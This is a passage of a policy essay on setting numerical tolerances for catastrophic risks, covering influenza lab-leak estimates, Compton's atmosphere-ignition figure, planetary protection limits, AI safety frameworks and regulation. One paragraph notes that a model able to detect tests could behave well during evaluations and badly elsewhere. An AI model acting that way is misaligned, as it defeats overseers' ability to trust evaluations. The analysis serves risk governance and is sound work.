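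In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) used the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years when no infections have been recorded. To support a probability of 1 in a million per laboratory-year, all 1,362 American laboratories that were at biosafety level 3 in 2008 would have to run for about 2,200 years without an infection. Lipsitch and Inglesby also cited a group of government laboratories that had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, which is about a 1 percent risk per person in a 2,000-hour working year.

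Other studies support the range for the second input. *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time for escape* (Klotz, 2015) cites two, with ranges of 5 to 15 percent and 1 to 30 percent. *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) adds that human error causes a large share of laboratory incidents, while Fouchier's case rests mostly on equipment.

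Fouchier replied in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"* (2015) that Klotz had given no scientific basis for adjusting the numbers to his precautions. His objection is reasonable, since an average laboratory's accident rate is probably too high for an unusually careful one. But neither side had data on how much difference the precautions make.

Under the formula from Ord and colleagues, even a small chance that Fouchier's allowance for precautions is badly wrong makes the total risk much higher than his estimate. If that chance is 1 in 10, and the risk in that case is the lower of Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, the total is 1 in 100,000 a year. If the chance is only 1 in 1,000, the total is still 1 in 10 million a year, about 3,300 times his estimate.

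A later and more detailed study by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific is much closer to his critics' view. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that the study put the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent.

The choice of estimate greatly changes the cumulative risk. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts 14 laboratories that, as of 2017, were working on bird flu viruses altered to spread through the air between mammals. Over 20 years, 14 such laboratories would together have a 3 to 24 percent chance of causing a pandemic on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures, and less than a 1 in 100 million chance on Fouchier's.

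### Whether to use numbers at all

When experts' estimates differ by a factor of millions, numbers can seem useless. An essay on AI in Breakthrough Journal criticises "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk" and favours examining the actual paths to disaster. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)* criticises a more specific habit, in which a writer assigns a strange claim a probability of, say, 1 percent without much new evidence and then argues from the enormous stakes, so that the whole argument depends on that modest-looking number.

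Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* warns about the effect on policy, since almost any sacrifice looks tolerable once extinction is on the other side of the calculation. It cites as a model the physicists who asked in 1942 whether an atomic bomb could set the atmosphere on fire and showed that the air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. They investigated a frightening idea well, but the Castle Bravo test showed that bomb designers' calculations could also fail. The article argues that such decisions should depend on probability rather than severity, which is hard to do without estimating the probability.

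Supporters of numerical estimates reply that people who avoid numbers are still guessing. A company that goes ahead without a stated tolerance has judged the remaining risk low enough. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer argue that it should publish the figure, "even if that number is itself a guess", so that others can criticise it. They are not neutral, since they expect honest figures to support stopping, but their request is fair to both sides. When Anthropic raised its rating of one risk from "very low" to "low", outsiders could not tell whether its estimate had doubled or risen a hundredfold.

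*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable when doing nothing is also a choice. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

Littlewood and Strigini describe both kinds of opponent in software. Some practitioners they respect think that estimating probabilities of design faults wastes effort and invites self-deception. Others defend the existing procedures by pointing to the difficulty of proving a probability as low as one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the two camps disagree about which practices better prevent accidents, which is itself a question about probabilities.

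Published numbers can still do harm by anchoring readers. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* raises this concern about Ord's table of estimates, which he meant only as orders of magnitude, but welcomes the table because it shows readers where they disagree with him. The influenza dispute supports the case for numbers. If Fouchier had written only that the risk was negligible, and his critics only that it was serious, nobody could have traced the disagreement to two inputs. But the dispute also supports the critics' complaint about precision, since "33 billion years" suggests knowledge that nobody had.

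### Working without a small number

An organisation that cannot show a risk is below one in a billion can still publish the upper bound its evidence supports and the number of trials behind it. A statement such as "No escapes in 300 laboratory-years, so at most 1 percent a year" is much easier to check than "negligible", though it sounds much less impressive. The bound should cover accidents nobody reported. For example, regular blood tests could reveal infections that staff never noticed.

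A range is more useful if it includes doubt about the method as well as the inputs. If the whole range is above the tolerance, that is enough to decide that the activity should stop, however wide the range is. If the range straddles the tolerance, the organisation at least knows which input to study next. Ord and colleagues suggest having other people repeat the calculations independently, and having one team assess the risk and another argue that the danger is real.

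Safety margins reduce the need for an exact estimate. For example, a town can build a spillway for twice the largest flood it expects. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this works because engineers understand how more water increases the stress on a dam. Software usually has no such scale, and a program that has handled a million inputs can fail on the next ordinary one. A margin for software or AI has to come from separate safeguards or from using a more cautious estimate, for instance by treating a calculated probability of 1 in a billion as 1 in a million.

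*Limits on exposure* reduce the risk whichever estimate is right. If two laboratories did the influenza research instead of 14, the 20-year chance of a pandemic would fall from 24 to 4 percent using Lipsitch and Inglesby's higher estimate, and by a factor of seven using Fouchier's. The drawback is losing the research that the other 12 would have done.

Increasing exposure slowly helps only if people watch for precursors and can stop. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a system with 1,000 failure-free hours has about a 1 percent chance of failing in the next ten hours, but a one in two chance of failing before it reaches 2,000 hours, however small the steps. A laboratory can stop by pausing its experiments, but a developer that has released a model for download can't take back the copies.

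## Stating a tolerance for a technology without precedent

An upper bound on a risk is of little use until someone has said how much risk is acceptable. Very few people have put a number on the acceptable risk of a global catastrophe. The best-known figure comes from the Manhattan Project.

### Compton's three in a million

When physicists asked in 1942 whether the bomb could start a runaway nuclear reaction in the atmosphere, J. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. The novelist Pearl Buck described her own conversation with Compton in a 1959 magazine article, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. By her account, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", but the calculated chance was slightly lower.

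If that is accurate, one official chose the figure in secret and justified it by the war. About 2.3 billion people were alive at the time, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 6,900 expected deaths. In the same article, Compton says that it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk the "final curtain on mankind", which seems to rule out accepting any risk.

The account is doubtful. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work on the bomb, found in 1942 that such a reaction was extremely unlikely, and a colleague's more detailed calculations later ruled it out. Bethe said in an interview that Compton had seen neither set of calculations (Horgan 2015, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent 2003) adds that the physicists' written analysis contains no probability and no basis for deriving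 one.

Bethe gave two explanations for the number. In 1976 he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. In 2000 he suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". Kent thinks Compton probably did state the number, because Compton never corrected an article that made him appear to have gambled with humanity's future.

The figure of three in a million is therefore worthless as an estimate of the risk, but it may still record what a senior official was willing to accept. People have confused the two. In 1975 a professor of radiation physics cited it as the calculated chance of disaster, and Bethe explained that the reaction was impossible. Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. A signed, written tolerance that included the reason for it would have prevented most of this confusion.

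### Contamination between planets

Space scientists have written down their limits. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires countries to avoid harmful contamination of other worlds and to protect the Earth from material that spacecraft bring back. The Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), an international scientific body, publishes guidelines for doing so, and its latest policy (COSPAR, 2026) includes the limits.

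| Event to avoid | Highest probability | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Contaminating a protected world, if no other figure applies | 1 in 1,000 | at least 50 years after arrival |
| A living microbe from Earth reaching a part of an icy world where it could multiply | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 years |
| An orbiter hitting Mars, unless it is as clean as a lander | 1 in 100 | first 20 years after launch |
| Part of the launch rocket hitting Mars | 1 in 10,000 | 50 years after launch |

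These limits protect science. If a microbe from a Florida launch site grew on Mars, researchers might later mistake it for Martian life. That would be a serious loss, but it would not kill anyone, so it is reasonable to accept a higher probability of it than of a reactor accident.

A panel of scientists and space agency representatives drafts the policy, and COSPAR's governing bureau approves it. Some of the people who choose the limits work for agencies that have to meet them. The policy is voluntary, and NASA adopts no part of it without the US government's agreement, according to the National Academies. The basic figure of one in a thousand goes back to 1960s guidelines quoted in a presentation on the National Academies website.

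Engineers can't measure a probability of contamination directly, so COSPAR limits the number of bacterial spores, which they can count. A Mars lander may carry at most 500,000 heat-resistant spores, and no more than 300 per square metre on average. This limit developed from calculations that aimed for a contamination probability of 1 in 10,000. For icy worlds, COSPAR recently changed its indicator of danger from liquid water to temperature. Some brines stay liquid at −40°C but are too salty for life, and no known organism from Earth can multiply below −28°C.

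The rules are stricter for samples returning from Mars, because people could be at risk. Since the late 1990s, planners have limited the chance of releasing even one unsterilised particle at least 0.2 microns across to 1 in a million. The European Science Foundation's *Mars Sample Return backward contamination* (2012), a review by 12 experts for the European Space Agency, calls this a "level of assurance" rather than a level of risk. The limit does not include an estimate of what an escaped particle would do.

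Converting a limit on the release of Mars material into a risk of harm would require knowing whether Mars has life, whether the sample contains any, and whether it could survive and do harm on Earth. If the combined chance were 1 in 1,000, a release limit of 1 in a million would allow a 1 in a billion chance of harm per mission. Nobody can estimate that combined chance, but engineers can estimate how often a seal fails. The American nuclear regulator similarly set limits on core damage as well as on deaths.

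The particle size also shows how a limit can go out of date. Biologists in 1999 thought that no free-living organism could be much smaller than 0.2 microns, but they have since found smaller ones. For that reason, and to cover particles like viruses, the review recommended lowering the size to 0.01 microns. It described the release of anything larger than 0.05 microns as unacceptable under any circumstances.

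The experts compared four versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should act against a serious danger before the science is settled. The strictest version forbids an activity unless its supporters can show that it poses no appreciable risk. They rejected this version because it would cancel the mission, and chose the one that requires the best available technology. The choice is practical, and most biologists expect a release to be harmless. But rejecting a version because it would cancel the mission assumes that the mission should go ahead, which a tolerance is supposed to help decide.

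### Extending existing limits to a million deaths

Another way to find a number is to extend a limit that already exists. Under the British many-deaths criterion, an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for a million deaths is

1/5,000 × 50/1,000,000 = 1 in 100 million a year

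Other rules for the slope give very different answers.

| How the limit tightens as deaths increase | Limit for a million deaths |
|---|---|
| In proportion up to 1,000 deaths, then not at all, as with American dams | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| In proportion throughout | 1 in 100 million a year |
| With an exponent of 1.2, as nuclear advisers once proposed | about 1 in 725 million a year |
| With the square of the number of deaths | 1 in 2 trillion a year |

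The starting point matters too. Kent begins with a British rule for nuclear waste sites, which allows a risk of about 1 in a million a year of killing roughly five people. For a catastrophe that kills all 6 billion people alive when he wrote, the same expected number of deaths gives

10⁻⁶ × 5 ÷ (6 × 10⁹) ≈ 10⁻¹⁵ a year

The many-deaths criterion, extended in proportion to 6 billion deaths, would be about 2,000 times looser.

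Kent's figure is based only on people alive today. If 10 billion people could live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, and each lived for 100 years, extinction would prevent 10¹⁷ lives. Counting those lives would tighten his limit to about 10⁻²² a year. He accepts that this is controversial, because it is hard to say who suffers the loss if people are never born.

One objection is that limits this strict would stop many kinds of useful work. Kent replies that nobody has yet identified much that they would stop, and that more research before an experiment could often lower the upper bound on its risk. He partly accepts a different objection, that he counts an experiment's possible harms but not its benefits. An experiment could lead to a discovery that saves many lives, and the chance of that need not be smaller than 10⁻¹⁵.

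Small risks from many technologies add up, so accepting every new risk that is smaller than the natural ones, as some people would, could allow a much larger total. Kent cites an estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for the impact of an asteroid 10 kilometres wide. If 100 technologies each added that much risk, the total would be 1 in a million a year.

These calculations show roughly what consistency with existing rules would require. A 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing a million people would be at least 100 times too high under every rule in the table. The calculations don't show that the British public has accepted any of these figures. The many-deaths criterion is a judgement about accidents at industrial sites, and applying it to a million deaths means multiplying the death toll by 20,000. Extending it this way also leaves open whether the limit applies to one laboratory, one company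 or an entire industry.

### What AI companies and lawmakers have stated

At the Seoul summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. As Koessler and colleagues note, companies may define those thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or by other factors. A company can therefore keep the promise with capability thresholds alone, without saying what probability of disaster it accepts.

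EU law places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, finished in July 2025, and giving the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets the code's criteria. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) points out that the code calls for "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts disagree about what it is.

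California's SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses the $1 billion figure. These definitions set a threshold for severity but not for probability, since "foreseeable and material" could mean a chance of 1 in 10 or 1 in 10,000.

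California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own published framework. This gives the framework some legal force, but it also gives the developer a reason to promise little. A court could hold a company to "we will keep the risk of a billion-dollar attack below 1 percent a year" much more easily than to "we will keep risks at an acceptable level."

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve developers' frameworks on 65 criteria. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, often because they used unmeasurable terms such as "severe". Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

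The scorers work for SaferAI, a nonprofit, and based their criteria on a framework that some of them helped write, so a low score partly measures disagreement with their approach. They also scored only what companies had written down. Still, the result on tolerances is hard to dispute, since a reader can check whether a document contains a number. The scores are also a year old, and *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, replacing its earlier commitments to pause with safety roadmaps and risk reports.

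### What experts think the risk is

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 how likely 24 kinds of AI risk were to cause a catastrophe within five years. The experts answered in three rounds and could read each other's reasons before revising their answers. If governments and companies carried on as usual, they put the chance at 10 percent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest estimate, for AI with dangerous capabilities, was 21.5 percent. Even with practical safeguards, five risks stayed above 10 percent:

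- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- concentration of power

A 10 percent chance over five years is about 2 percent a year, or about two million times the limit of 1 in 100 million, but the two figures measure different things. A catastrophe in the survey could be more than a million deaths, a financial loss of more than $100 billion, or damage to democracy on a global scale. By one estimate, ordinary cybercrime already costs $500 billion a year, so an expert could expect a $100 billion loss from AI without expecting mass deaths.

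Even if only a thousandth of the 10 percent concerned a million deaths, the risk would be about 1 in 48,000 a year, still some 2,000 times the limit. So the gap is probably real if the experts are even roughly right, but nobody can check whether they are. Saeri and colleagues describe the figures as averages of personal beliefs and warn that small changes in how they defined each level of harm could move a risk across the 10 percent line. They used 10 percent to compare the risks with each other and did not propose it as a limit. They asked the experts how large each risk was and how concerned they were about it, but not how much risk they would accept.

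### Marginal risk and a rising baseline

Several developers avoid stating a total risk by considering only marginal risk, meaning the risk their model adds to that from other companies' models. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a company whose release raises by 0.01 percent the chance that someone acquires a biological weapon.

There is a good argument that a company deciding about one release needs to know what difference that release would make. If anyone can download a model and use it to learn how to attack a power grid, keeping an equally capable model off the market prevents few attacks and denies its benefits to everyone else.

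A risk tolerance set relative to existing technology has a moving baseline. Suppose the chance of a disastrous AI-assisted attack is 1 in 10,000 a year, and each company promises that a new model will raise the risk by no more than 10 percent over what is already available. Even if every company keeps its promise, each release can raise the baseline for the next, so the total risk can keep growing.

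| Releases | Total risk compared with the start | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 times | 1 in 9,100 |
| 20 | 6.7 times | 1 in 1,500 |
| 50 | 117 times | 1 in 85 |

Nobody has decided to accept a risk of 1 in 85. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry without anyone deciding to accept the added risk.

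The Financial Stability Board has a rule against basing limits strictly on comparison with peers, and the case for such a rule is stronger in AI than in banking. When a bank copies a careless rival, its own shareholders are the first to lose money, whereas an AI company that does so mostly puts other people at risk.

One solution is to fix the baseline at a particular date and limit the total increase in risk since then. If the limit in the example were twice the starting risk, the eighth release would exceed it. That release might come from the most careful company, which would have to wait because seven others had used up the allowed increase. A company can't manage a total that depends on its competitors, so someone else has to manage it.

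### Limits for a whole industry

Bank regulators face a similar problem in a boom, when each bank's loans can look sound while total lending grows beyond what the economy can repay. The Basel rules let national authorities respond by requiring every bank to hold extra capital, called the *countercyclical buffer*. As a guide, authorities use the credit-to-GDP gap, the amount by which lending as a percentage of GDP exceeds its long-run trend.

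In the Basel Committee's reference formula, the buffer is zero until the gap reaches 2 percentage points, then rises in a straight line to 2.5 percent of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10 points. At a gap of 6 points, the imaginary bank with €100 billion of such assets would need another €1.25 billion of capital. Its capital above the requirement would shrink from €4 billion to €2.75 billion, which no longer covers its €3 billion appetite. It would have to lend less or raise capital. Authorities may depart from the formula but must explain their decision publicly. When the boom ends, they can release the buffer so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

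Mehta wants a similar system for the AI models that companies use internally, which are often more capable than the ones they sell. A government coordinator would tighten requirements for the whole industry when capabilities increased quickly. Three measures would determine how much testing, auditing and isolation each model needs.

*Effective compute-at-risk* estimates how much damage a model could do if it pursued harmful aims. It multiplies the computing power used in training by two scores between 0 and 1, one for the model's autonomy and one for how many systems and people it can affect. A completely isolated model would score zero however capable it was, so Mehta adds a minimum. A more serious weakness is that the baseline moves, because both scores are relative to the leading system in the industry. If every company's models became twice as autonomous, their autonomy scores would stay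 the same, and the measure would rise only if computing power did.

*Cumulative red-team hours* counts the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. The indicator weights each hour by the tester's independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals counts five times as much as an hour with only the public interface. Mehta describes the weights as placeholders. A company could raise its total by paying for more hours of the same tests, so he suggests discounting repeated tests.

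The *alignment robustness score* measures how consistently a model refuses harmful requests and follows its rules under pressure. A model that can detect tests and behaves well during them would score highly, even if it behaves badly elsewhere.

Companies would have a strong incentive to improve all three numbers without reducing the risk. Banks have done this with their own risk models, and the Basel Committee responded by requiring a bank's own calculation of its risk-weighted assets to be at least 72.5 percent of the result from the standard method. For AI, Mehta proposes standard scoring tables and publishing both the company's figure and the standard one.

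He also wants requirements to relax when progress slows, partly because rules that sometimes loosen are more likely to survive a change of government. The analogy with banks seems weak here. A bank that has stopped growing may need to use its buffer to absorb losses, but a model that can help build a weapon is just as dangerous a year later, even if nobody has built a better one. Slower progress might justify fewer new tests, but not weaker protection against theft of the model.

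Mehta acknowledges other differences between banking and AI. Nobody can audit an AI capability the way accountants audit a bank's capital. Once a dangerous AI system had spread, no institution could do the equivalent of a central bank lending to the financial system in a crisis. He also acknowledges that ratios and buffers could make AI regulation look rigorous without the conditions that make them work in banking. He proposes testing the system in exercises before anyone relies on it.

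None of his three measures is a probability of harm, so the system would respond to rising risk without defining how much is too much. A regulator could instead set a total acceptable probability of harm and divide it among developers, as aviation regulators divided theirs among 100 failure conditions. If the total were 1 in 100 million a year and twelve developers had equal shares, each would get 1 in 1.2 billion. A new developer's share would have to come from the others. Nobody can show that a developer meets such a figure, so in practice the shares would have to apply to countable events, such as model thefts or containment failures.

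### Who should set the number

Developers currently set their own risk limits, mostly without stating them. They know their systems best and can revise a threshold in weeks. Koessler and colleagues encourage them to start experimenting with explicit risk thresholds now, which would at least let others criticise those limits. But a developer keeps much of the profit from a risky release, while other people bear most of the harm. In the 2026 survey, experts considered AI users and the public most vulnerable to the risks, and developers and governments most responsible for reducing them.

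Physicists' treatment of collider risks shows what can go wrong when the people who want to proceed also decide what is safe. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) recounts that when the public grew worried about strange matter, a panel of physicists told the Brookhaven laboratory that theory "firmly excluded" a disaster and that a delay was unnecessary. According to Kent, the first version of the panel's paper also used the Moon's survival to derive upper bounds on the risk. The paper described one of these bounds, about 1 in 10,000 over the life of the experiment, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

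The physicists removed that wording after Kent objected, and wrote that they would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had by then approved the experiment, partly because of the first version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again.

A second group of physicists gave an upper bound of 2 in 100 million over ten years and called it "safe and stringent". Multiplying that bound by 6 billion people gives at most 120 expected deaths. Kent doubts that the government would have approved an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. The leader of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called that multiplication "absurd". The theoretical arguments for the collider's safety were strong, but the episode shows that excellent physicists had not thought carefully about acceptable risk before they offered reassurance.

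Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice. Regulators can apply one limit to every company, so a careful developer doesn't lose customers to a careless one. They can also hold public consultations, as the American nuclear regulator did before it adopted its safety goals. But they depend on companies for much of their information, and the industry can hire their staff or influence their rules. Mehta also warns that a government could use safety reports to spy on developers or punish those it dislikes. He suggests legally limiting how officials may use the data and having the system expire unless lawmakers renew it.

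The strongest argument for involving the public is that they bear the risk. Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, argue that companies must not decide alone what is "safe enough", and that government, academics and civil society should help set the thresholds. They point out that food and drug makers are not the only judges of their own products. The public would also receive many of the benefits of AI, so it has reason to weigh them against the risks.

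But public opinion is hard to turn into a number. Few people have a settled view on whether 1 in a million is much better than 1 in 10,000, and their answers may depend on how a pollster words the question. Kent found no controversy over Compton's figure when it appeared in a popular magazine in 1959. He thinks policy should rest on the majority's view of questions such as how much future generations count, but admits that nobody knows what that view is.

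Different bodies can take on these roles. An elected legislature, after public consultation, could decide what probability of a million deaths is intolerable, since that is a judgement about values. A regulator with technical staff could translate that tolerance into capability thresholds and required safeguards. Developers would supply the evidence and could set stricter limits for themselves. Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform capability thresholds without fully determining them, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. That seems right for now, provided the regulator also publishes the tolerance, so that people can see when a capability threshold no longer matches it.

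Kent recommends that people agree on limits on acceptable risk before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and that they include experts who have no stake in it. It is too late to do this before the first dangerous AI models, but a legislature could still set a tolerance before the next generation.

A national legislature can't consent to this risk on behalf of people abroad, who would also die in a pandemic that began with its companies' models. COSPAR's 2026 limits are a partial precedent. Scientists and space agencies from rival countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on them, though each country still decides whether to follow them.
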